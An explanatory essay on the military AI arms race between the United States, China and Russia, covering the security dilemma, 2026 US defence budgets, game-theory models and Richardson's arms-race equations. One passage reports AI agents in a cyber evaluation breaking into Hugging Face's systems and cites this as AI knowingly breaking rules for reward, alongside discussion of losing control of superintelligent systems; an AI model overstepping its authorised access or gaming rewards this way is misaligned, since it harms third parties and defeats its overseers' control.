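# The arms race in military and surveillance AI between great powers, and whether it could end in mutual destruction

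## What are the great powers racing to build, and what would count as mutual destruction?

A military AI arms race is a competition in which states develop artificial intelligence for war and internal security, in large part because their rivals are doing the same. Analysts have described one since the mid-2010s, chiefly between the United States and China, with Russia usually as the third party. Political leaders have encouraged the description. Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world", and Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's line as a sign that a racing narrative has taken hold in the United States. It also judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to the most advanced systems, so the label "arms race" needs some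 care.

### The kinds of AI at issue

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without human intervention, though states have not agreed on a definition. Most weapons called autonomous still involve a human somewhere in the decision. The American ship Sea Hunter can spend long periods at sea without a crew and steer itself in and out of port. A vessel like this becomes an autonomous weapon only when it carries arms and its software is allowed to decide when to fire them.

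Decision-support systems leave the firing to people but shape what those people see. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, uses machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video. It reportedly does not fire on targets it has designated. The worry is that officers who do not recognise the software's limits will rely on it too heavily, especially in a crisis.

In cyber operations, AI helps to break into an opponent's computer networks or keep intruders out of one's own. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. A military could use the same skills against an opponent.

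Intelligence and population surveillance both rely on sifting more images, messages and records than human analysts could read. Police can use software to match faces from street cameras against a database, and an intelligence agency can use much the same software to look for a foreign officer in a crowd. The Biden administration cited both military and surveillance uses as the reason for restricting exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

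All of these build on general-purpose frontier models, the most capable systems that AI companies train at any given time. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes AI as enabling other technologies, including robotics, cyber capabilities, hypersonic flight and the tracking of objects in space. Consumer products can therefore move quickly into military use. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that the US Department of Defense use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help train a battlefield management system, and in January 2024 OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses. The companies' longer-term aim is artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far surpass that level.

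Human control, the requirement that a person make a given military decision, limits how much of this work a state may hand to machines. In common usage, a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until someone approves, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. But *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that both the definitions and the national positions remain unclear. Two states can therefore promise "human control" and mean different things by it.

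The ambiguity is most serious for nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, militaries are integrating AI into all aspects of their operations, potentially including nuclear command, control and communications (the systems leaders use to learn of an attack and send launch orders). Several nations have promised not to delegate the launch decision to AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep this promise, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision.

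### The security dilemma

The standard explanation for why states build such things even if they would rather be left in peace is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without any authority above them have to fear attack, so they gather power to be safe. Their power makes the others less safe and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since nobody in such a world ever feels entirely secure, the cycle has no natural stopping point.

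*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the fullest account of how the circle works and when it weakens. Its central observation is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, whatever that state intends. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germany knew that such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own before the First World War, Britain objected that the ships could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain.

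Governments that do not see this mechanism make it worse. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one is chasing them. A government that reasons this way treats a rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions and sees expense as the only drawback of building more arms.

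Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to answer a rival. Suppose 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of attacking force. If one state adds $100 million, its rival can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state needs only $25 million to answer that, and the build-up dies away. If cancelling a dollar takes two dollars, the rival must spend $200 million, the first state answers with $400 million, and the spending keeps growing. The balance also matters in a crisis, because when striking first brings an advantage, even a government that wants peace has a reason to do so.

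The other variable is whether rivals can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons first. Jervis thought that a clear difference between the two nearly abolishes the dilemma, whereas an advantage for the defence only softens it. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

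| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises reward whoever strikes first | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe at once |
| Rivals can tell them apart | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; an attacker gives warning | Doubly stable |

In Jervis's view, Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. The weapons of the day actually favoured the defence, and the powers could have made their frontiers almost impregnable if they had understood this. A mistaken belief that a technology favours attack can therefore do much of the damage that a real advantage would.

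No one has settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could help attackers, for instance by letting them invent new biological weapons, along with arguments that defenders will find adequate countermeasures. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by showing rivals what works, but they think the effect on great-power war depends partly on whether AI favours attack or defence. A greater offensive advantage may not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that their welfare is highest when defence is strongly favoured, falls to its lowest somewhere in the middle, and rises again as offence gains more of an advantage.

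Offence is especially hard to tell from defence in software. Jervis's benign cases depend on physical facts. A fort cannot move into a neighbour's territory, and a state that wants to attack must usually spend a fair amount of time acquiring equipment it cannot hide. Neither limit applies to a program that finds flaws in computer code, which helps both defenders who repair the flaws and intruders who exploit them, and takes moments to copy. An update could change what a drone can do without changing how it looks. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and even developers' own measurements of what their systems can do are imprecise.

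*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint that compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological arms across eight dimensions, calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, since the two are the same technology in different settings. Inspectors can at least tell an industrial chemical from a weaponised agent, and nuclear weapons involve material that they can observe.

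This probably goes too far. A rule can forbid a use without forbidding the technique behind it. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch, for example, would not affect civilian language models, though verifying compliance would be a separate problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this more hopeful view and looks to decades of chemical, biological and nuclear arms control for ways to separate permitted from prohibited uses. The largest AI systems also need chips and data centres, which are physical objects in particular places. For now, though, AI belongs in the upper row of the table, where a cautious government cannot infer a rival's intentions from its programmes and has reason to assume the worst.

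### Deterrence, decisive advantage and loss of control

Nuclear weapons made states' safety depend on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would find unacceptable. Deterrence requires second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable force. Missile submarines provide this well because they are hard to find. When both sides have this capability, neither has a reason to attack, even though neither can defend its cities.

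Jervis argued that the result resembles a world in which defence has the advantage. Protecting the retaliatory force costs much less than trying to destroy it, so a state need not match every increase on the other side, and nobody gains by striking first. A missile shield over a city, or a better way of finding submarines, would look defensive to its owner, but by this logic it is offensive because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. States do not always consider their deterrents sufficient, however. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps.

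A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Against a nuclear-armed state, that would presumably require neutralising its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues review possible ways to do this, including an AI that locates submarines and mobile launchers, or one that makes a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and other analysts who expect espionage to erode any lead quickly. Governments' belief that such an advantage is attainable may be enough to cause an arms race.

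Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The Hugging Face break-in falls short of this, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them. Rendall and colleagues still cite the case as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they are trained on. They worry about systems much more capable than the people trying to correct them. Such a system might harm humans without being hostile, for instance by consuming resources they need while it pursues some other goal.

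### Three ways for no side to gain

The claim that nobody wins an arms race can mean different things. In the mildest sense, the two sides remain equal but face higher costs and more risk. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan frontier, where Russia might build one too. If both did, it argued, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum recommended building anyway and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An AI race could end the same way, with both powers having better weapons and neither being safer. If those weapons also leave less time for decisions, both powers are in more danger than when they started. Even so, both states survive this outcome and can still change course.

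Governments could also fight a war that ruins both sides, even if neither wanted it. One might attack because it expected to be weaker later or believed it was about to be attacked, or a clash might escalate without any leader deciding that it should. Taiwan is the obvious place to worry about, since its status is disputed and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI may contribute to such a war, but most of the damage could come from nuclear weapons that have existed for decades.

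AI that neither side controls could cause a catastrophe even in peacetime. It could begin in a laboratory in whichever country was ahead, and being ahead would offer no protection. There are many historical examples of expensive stalemates and great-power wars, though none of those wars was fought with large nuclear arsenals on both sides. There is no historical record of a superintelligent system out of human control, so the evidence for that risk comes only from theory and the behaviour of much weaker systems.

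Rendall and colleagues list three dangers that differ slightly from these outcomes: being overtaken by a rival, war, and loss of control. Being overtaken is a disaster for the loser, but it is an ordinary defeat because the other side gains something. Mutual destruction requires all the main rivals to suffer damage far greater than anything they could have gained from the race. Parity does not meet that standard, however much it costs, but a nuclear war or a large enough AI catastrophe could.

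Mutual destruction is easily confused with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for a condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked. The prospect of that destruction deterred war. Mutual destruction is the outcome that deterrence was meant to prevent. It never happened in the decades the superpowers lived under that condition, though Rendall and colleagues regard it as a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run.

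## Is there really an arms race in military AI?

Some analysts deny that the great powers are in an AI arms race. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers used the phrase as a warning, writing in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. By 2019 politicians were using it to demand more effort. Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* in response to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said that the United States was in danger of losing the AI arms race to China. They thought that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

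### What would count as one

The best-known sceptic is Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) tests the label against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, rather than domestic pressures. Defence budgets have historically grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by as much as 25. Under this definition, a state that is only modernising its forces is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

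Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on rivalry and comparable strength, but spending fell short. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI-related research in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose culture can absorb the technology.

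These percentages show AI's share of a budget, not how fast spending on it is growing. Wallace was concerned with the growth of military spending as a whole. The American figures for 2026 are detailed enough to show the growth of both the total budget and the AI spending within it.

### The American budget, with and without Congress

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 44 per cent more than it received for 2026. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the request included $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors and commanders across the services. Most of this, $46 billion, was for government-owned computing infrastructure called "AI Arsenal". Another $2.3 billion was for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project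 Maven, and a related network for directing fire.

The department also requested $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, about four times the $13.4 billion requested a year earlier in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). Much of the new money was meant for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier drone initiative. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts DAWG's budget at $225.9 million in 2026 and the request for 2027 at $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

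Not all of this spending is on AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the cost of the central drone programme, Drone Dominance, at $53.6 billion. About $14.4 billion of that would go to defending against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics, and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and upkeep. Another $16.9 billion would buy the drones themselves, and only $4.5 billion would pay for the software and controls that let them work together. The wider category of "autonomous and remotely operated systems" also includes aircraft that a person flies from the ground.

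A bigger problem is that most of the increase depends on a law that Congress may never pass. The administration put $350 billion of its request into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. That bill would supply $39.2 billion of the money for autonomous systems and at least $46 billion of the money for AI.

| Fiscal year 2027 | Full request | Without the reconciliation bill |
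|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Growth over 2026, before inflation | 44% | 9% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $14.8 billion |
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | $12.5 billion at most |
| AI and command networks as a share of the total | 4% | About 1% |

In the right-hand column, AI would return to the share that Scharre described, and autonomous systems would get only about a tenth more than in the previous year's request. The two AI shares are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 estimate covered research and the 2027 figure includes data centres and command networks. However, the broader definition should make the 2027 share look larger.

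Congress has so far stayed much closer to that column. In June 2026 Mitch McConnell, the Republican chair of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said a new reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option", as Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, answered that the department would consider cutting some expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. The House Appropriations Committee then approved $1 billion for DAWG and called the administration's funding plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

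The Senate committee's draft followed in November and also cut the request for the Golden Dome missile shield (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary funding to make it more predictable. Little of that money goes to the drones. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG.

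The United States may have crossed Wallace's threshold for an arms race anyway, since he measures total growth. Its defence budget grew by about 17 per cent in fiscal 2026, largely because an earlier reconciliation law had supplied some $150 billion. That figure counts money Congress has made available, which the Pentagon spends over several years, so actual spending will rise more gradually. Still, the totals no longer support the argument that American military growth is normal. Whether AI funding grows that fast depends on a bill that senior Republicans do not want.

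### China and Russia

Neither of the other powers publishes anything comparable. China announces an official defence budget each year but gives little detail about programmes. The budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, faster than Wallace's historical norm but below his threshold for an arms race. Outside analysts generally think the true total is higher, but the reported growth rate could still be correct if the government understates its spending by the same proportion every year.

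China's intentions are easier to document than its purchases. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, sensors and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described such warfare as on the horizon, admitted that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and accused the United States of intensifying competition among the major powers. According to Scharre, some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, and American writers call much the same idea "hyperwar". The two militaries are evidently thinking about the same future. But officers can write about a kind of war for years before anyone buys the equipment for it, so doctrine is weak evidence of how fast China is arming.

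Russia keeps much of its military budget secret. Its overall spending has risen steeply since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but a state at war has reasons to spend that have little to do with American or Chinese AI. Evidence from the front is more useful. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, write that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, though this doesn't show how often crews let them do so. Russia and Ukraine may well be reacting to each other's military AI more closely than any other two countries today, because each has to deal with the other's drones every day, but Ukraine is not a great power.

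### Who is reacting to whom?

American officials do cite their rivals to justify their budgets, as one would expect in an arms race. The Department of Defense listed "China's unprecedented military buildup" among the dangers its 2026 budget was meant to address. In the 2027 documents, the department presents the AI Arsenal as a way to "win the AI arms race", and a smaller set of AI projects as a way to stay ahead of adversaries.

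The same documents give many other reasons. The department complains that its existing clusters of AI processors are disconnected, bought piecemeal and financially unsustainable, which would be a good argument for central data centres even without competition from China. In the briefing slides in its *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Department of War promises that investment in new capabilities will create hundreds of thousands of jobs. When the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, presented the drone request to reporters, he said that drones were changing the battlefield and called the request the largest such investment in American history, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The documents also describe Drone Dominance as building on the lessons of recent conflicts.

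One of those conflicts was with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), officials have said that a supplementary funding request for operations against Iran could include weapons that also appear in the 2027 budget. Some spending that looks like preparation for a contest with China may therefore be for the war with Iran. The overlap in funding does not show how much AI contributed to choosing targets there.

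The motives behind the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, are just as mixed. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component. The command is still a plan, and MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* puts its creation about a year away.

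Hegseth justified the command by arguing that Ukraine shows the value of a system built to adapt quickly. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the aim as fixing a Pentagon procurement system that cannot keep up with technology. In the same speech, Hegseth announced a study of future warfare under Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Musk and Luckey have a commercial interest in what the study recommends, because their companies sell to the military.

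Neither kind of statement is strong evidence of motive. Officials who want money from Congress have good reason to mention China whether or not it motivated them, and officials who want to avoid a diplomatic quarrel have reason to talk about procurement. A rival also has to plan for the drones, whatever Washington's reasons for buying them. But Wallace's definition requires the rivalry to drive the spending, and on the American side it is plainly one cause among several. The Chinese white paper suggests that Beijing is reacting to the United States generally, though it does not tie any particular AI programme to an American one.

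### How close are the two countries?

States that believe they are nearly level with their rivals have more reason to fear falling behind than states with a secure lead or no hope of one. Arbel and Tokson think American leads in AI are short. Their main example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI explained little about how the model worked, but its release proved that the approach was viable at scale, and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. On this view, a country that speeds up its own AI development tends to speed up its rival's too.

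The four-month gap is only the time between two releases, though, and the evidence is getting old. It does not show how long either company had been working, or whether the next advance will spread as easily. Copying also makes the gap harder to interpret. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. A laboratory that learns this way can stay close behind the leader for years without being able to overtake it.

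Broader measures do not settle the question either. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* finds that the available statistics conflict and can be selected to support almost any conclusion, although on balance they point to an American lead. The American private sector has twice as many AI researchers, for example. Arbel and Tokson observed in May 2026 that AI companies were changing places on the leaderboards every month. Those rankings mostly compare general-purpose models on civilian tasks, so they are weak evidence of whose drones can find a target when their signals are jammed, or whose officers know when to distrust the software. If Scharre is right that the real contest is over adoption, a country could have the best models and still field the less capable force.

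How long a lead lasts probably depends on its source. The United States and its allies have kept some technologies to themselves for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these require enormous investment and manufacturing skill that can't be copied like software. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI resembled these technologies more when progress depended mainly on computing power, and that OpenAI's o1 model moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. If computing power becomes decisive again, American leads should last longer.

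### Does the sceptical case survive?

Scharre's argument about spending was sound in 2021 but is now much weaker. The American defence budget has grown at a rate that Wallace would have called abnormal, and the administration has requested substantial funding for AI and autonomy. The argument still has some force because Congress has not agreed to most of the increase, and China's published budget does not show the simultaneous surge that the definition requires. At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that the United States is attempting a rapid build-up, but only partial evidence of a race.

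Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He expects its largest effects on national power to come through the civilian economy, as they did with industrialisation. For example, Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent. Most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, so including it in spending totals would increase them but make "arms race" a less accurate description.

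This is a good reason not to treat every data centre as a weapon, but it does not rule out a race to build weapons that use AI. Steel and steam power were also general-purpose technologies, and Britain and Germany used them in a naval race that Scharre himself cites as a classic arms race. The drones in the 2027 request are armaments, just as battleships were.

Arbel and Tokson make a different objection, that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Getting to the Moon first was a definite event. Military AI capabilities accumulate and others soon copy them, so the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer the rival, cripple it or terrify it into submission. They consider one exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owner's lead keeps growing, but doubt it because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. The objection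 is a good answer to politicians who talk as if the contest will soon be over. It is a weaker reason to reject the term "arms race", since the naval and nuclear races had no finish line either. They went on until one side gave up, ran out of money or agreed to stop, and they were dangerous partly because neither side could say how much would be enough.

If an arms race only means a build-up that each side pursues in substantial part because of the other, the United States and China are probably in the early stages of one. Scharre's preferred description, a security dilemma, fits the evidence better because it does not require any particular rate of spending and allows that each government may also be arming for its own reasons. He concedes that one part of the competition resembles an arms race in the sense biologists use for predators and prey, because each side has to automate more to keep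 up with the other's speed.

### What the phrase does

Leaders who believe they are in a race tend to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hegseth has argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson group this argument with several domestic decisions. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety-reporting rules for AI companies soon after taking office, and his administration later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". Lobbyists invoked China when they asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Some of these people may have wanted less regulation anyway and used China as a convenient reason. Commercial rivalry would also push companies to hurry even if nobody mentioned China.

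The danger in the armed forces is that commanders field systems before anyone has tested them properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a particular aerodynamic hazard. That hazard then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. If anything, this makes the example more worrying, since a belief that China is about to field a system first would add to the pressure from the deadlines the Pentagon already sets itself.

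Scharre understands why officials seldom dwell on these risks. Officials trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy do not want to describe the technology as immature, and they may fear that talking about the risks would discourage AI engineers from working with the military. He would still prefer them to discuss the risks openly and spend visibly on testing, which might encourage other states to do the same.

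Arbel and Tokson suggest that talk of a race can create one, because each government takes the other's promise to win as a sign of hostile intent. This extends the security dilemma from weapons to speeches, and it is plausible. But they do not identify a Chinese programme that began in answer to American rhetoric, and the drones would still exist if governments stopped using the phrase "arms race". Since Scharre wrote, the phrase has moved from speeches and headlines into the Pentagon's official case for its budget. A cautious planner in Beijing would have to take it seriously there, even if Congress never provides most of the money.

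## How can a race leave every side worse off?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It explains why sensible governments make decisions like the British railway recommendation of 1903. It also shows that two races can look alike but need different remedies.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two equally strong states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoff, a number for how much it values each result. The rival's table is identical.

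| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 5 | 2 |

Racing brings a state 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does (game theorists say it "dominates"). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not help, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

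If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, the best answer to a racing rival is still to race, but the best answer to a rival that holds back is now to hold back too, since 4 is more than 3. The game now has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Either both hold back and get 4 each, or both race and get 2 each. In this kind of game, called an assurance game, both states would rather hold back together, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will, because holding back alone brings 0.

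In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, such as by punishing whoever breaks it. In the assurance game, convincing reassurance could be enough, but only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If one government values racing alone at 5 and the other values it at 3, the first will race regardless, and the second does best to race in reply. One government that expects to gain from winning can therefore start a race that the other never wanted.

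### Which game are the great powers playing?

The answer depends on whether a state would be better off racing alone than if nobody raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the question to four factors: the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, the capability gap between the rivals, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

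Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls the contest in military AI a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the United States and China would both be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. This description is plausible for drones and targeting software, because a state that alone had much better drones would gain an advantage it could use, with little risk of being ruined by its own drones.

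Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) see their situation in the same way, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). They typically assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that their country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They reject it because they think racing adds several catastrophic risks and may not bring the expected dominance. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

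Some models make racing the dominant strategy by leaving out the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". A state that pauses to make its AI safer must lose by this measure, because its capability falls behind and the formula doesn't count the added safety. The paper's reason for valuing capability over safety is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. Governments may well think this way, but a formula that only describes their priorities can't show that those priorities serve them well.

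Both sides may also prefer a race. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player scores 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Game theorists call this ordering "Deadlock", and two such players would have no reason to negotiate. But the game changes because unsafe players accumulate a risk of disaster over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. On these figures, the race leaves both worse off only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent.

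### The case for an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. The builders might also lose control of the system. If it could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would endanger its owner too, and it would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

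These dangers reduce the value of racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, racing alone is worth 2, compared with 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They do not claim that states would give up the race for humanity's sake. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as equally bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building it below 10 per cent.

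The argument is persuasive against people who make both assumptions, but it doesn't cover the whole military AI race. The three dangers come from superintelligence and hardly apply to a better drone. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and they suggest separate agreements for specific technologies such as autonomous drones. The great powers could easily be in a prisoner's dilemma over the weapons they are buying now and in an assurance game over the systems their companies hope to build.

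Governments also act on the payoffs they believe they face. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests he, at least, would put the value of racing alone closer to 5 than to 3. If Beijing thinks Washington sees the contest that way, it has reason to race even if it would rather not.

### Richardson's equations

The payoff tables treat racing as a single decision, whereas real build-ups go on for years and can speed up or die away. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as follows, where x and y are the arms of two countries and the left-hand side of each is the rate at which those arms grow:

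dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts. The burden of its own arms slows each country down, and *a* and *b* measure how much. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make each country arm even if its rival had no arms. The build-up levels off if the burdens outweigh the reactions, that is, if *a* times *b* is greater than *k* times *l*.

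In a simple case, every burden and grievance is 1 and both countries have the same reaction coefficient. If neither reacts to the other, each settles at 1 unit of arms. With a coefficient of 0.5, each settles at 2 units. With 0.9, each settles at 10, nine of which exist only because the countries react to each other. If the coefficient is 1 or more, they never settle. The two countries remain equal in every case, so the extra arms give neither an advantage.

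Small increases in suspicion therefore matter much more when rivals already react strongly. Smith notes that adding a third country can also make a race unstable, even if every pair would be stable alone. In the example above, two countries with a coefficient of 0.5 settle at 2 units each, but three countries that each react this strongly to both of the others never settle. This is a reason not to treat Russia as a minor part of the contest between the United States and China.

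The model leaves out budget limits and strategy. Richardson himself said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also does not specify whether "arms" means spending, warships or the accuracy of missiles, which is a serious gap for AI, where quality matters more than numbers. Richardson suggested that endless growth in the equations could lead to war, but as Smith points out, it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

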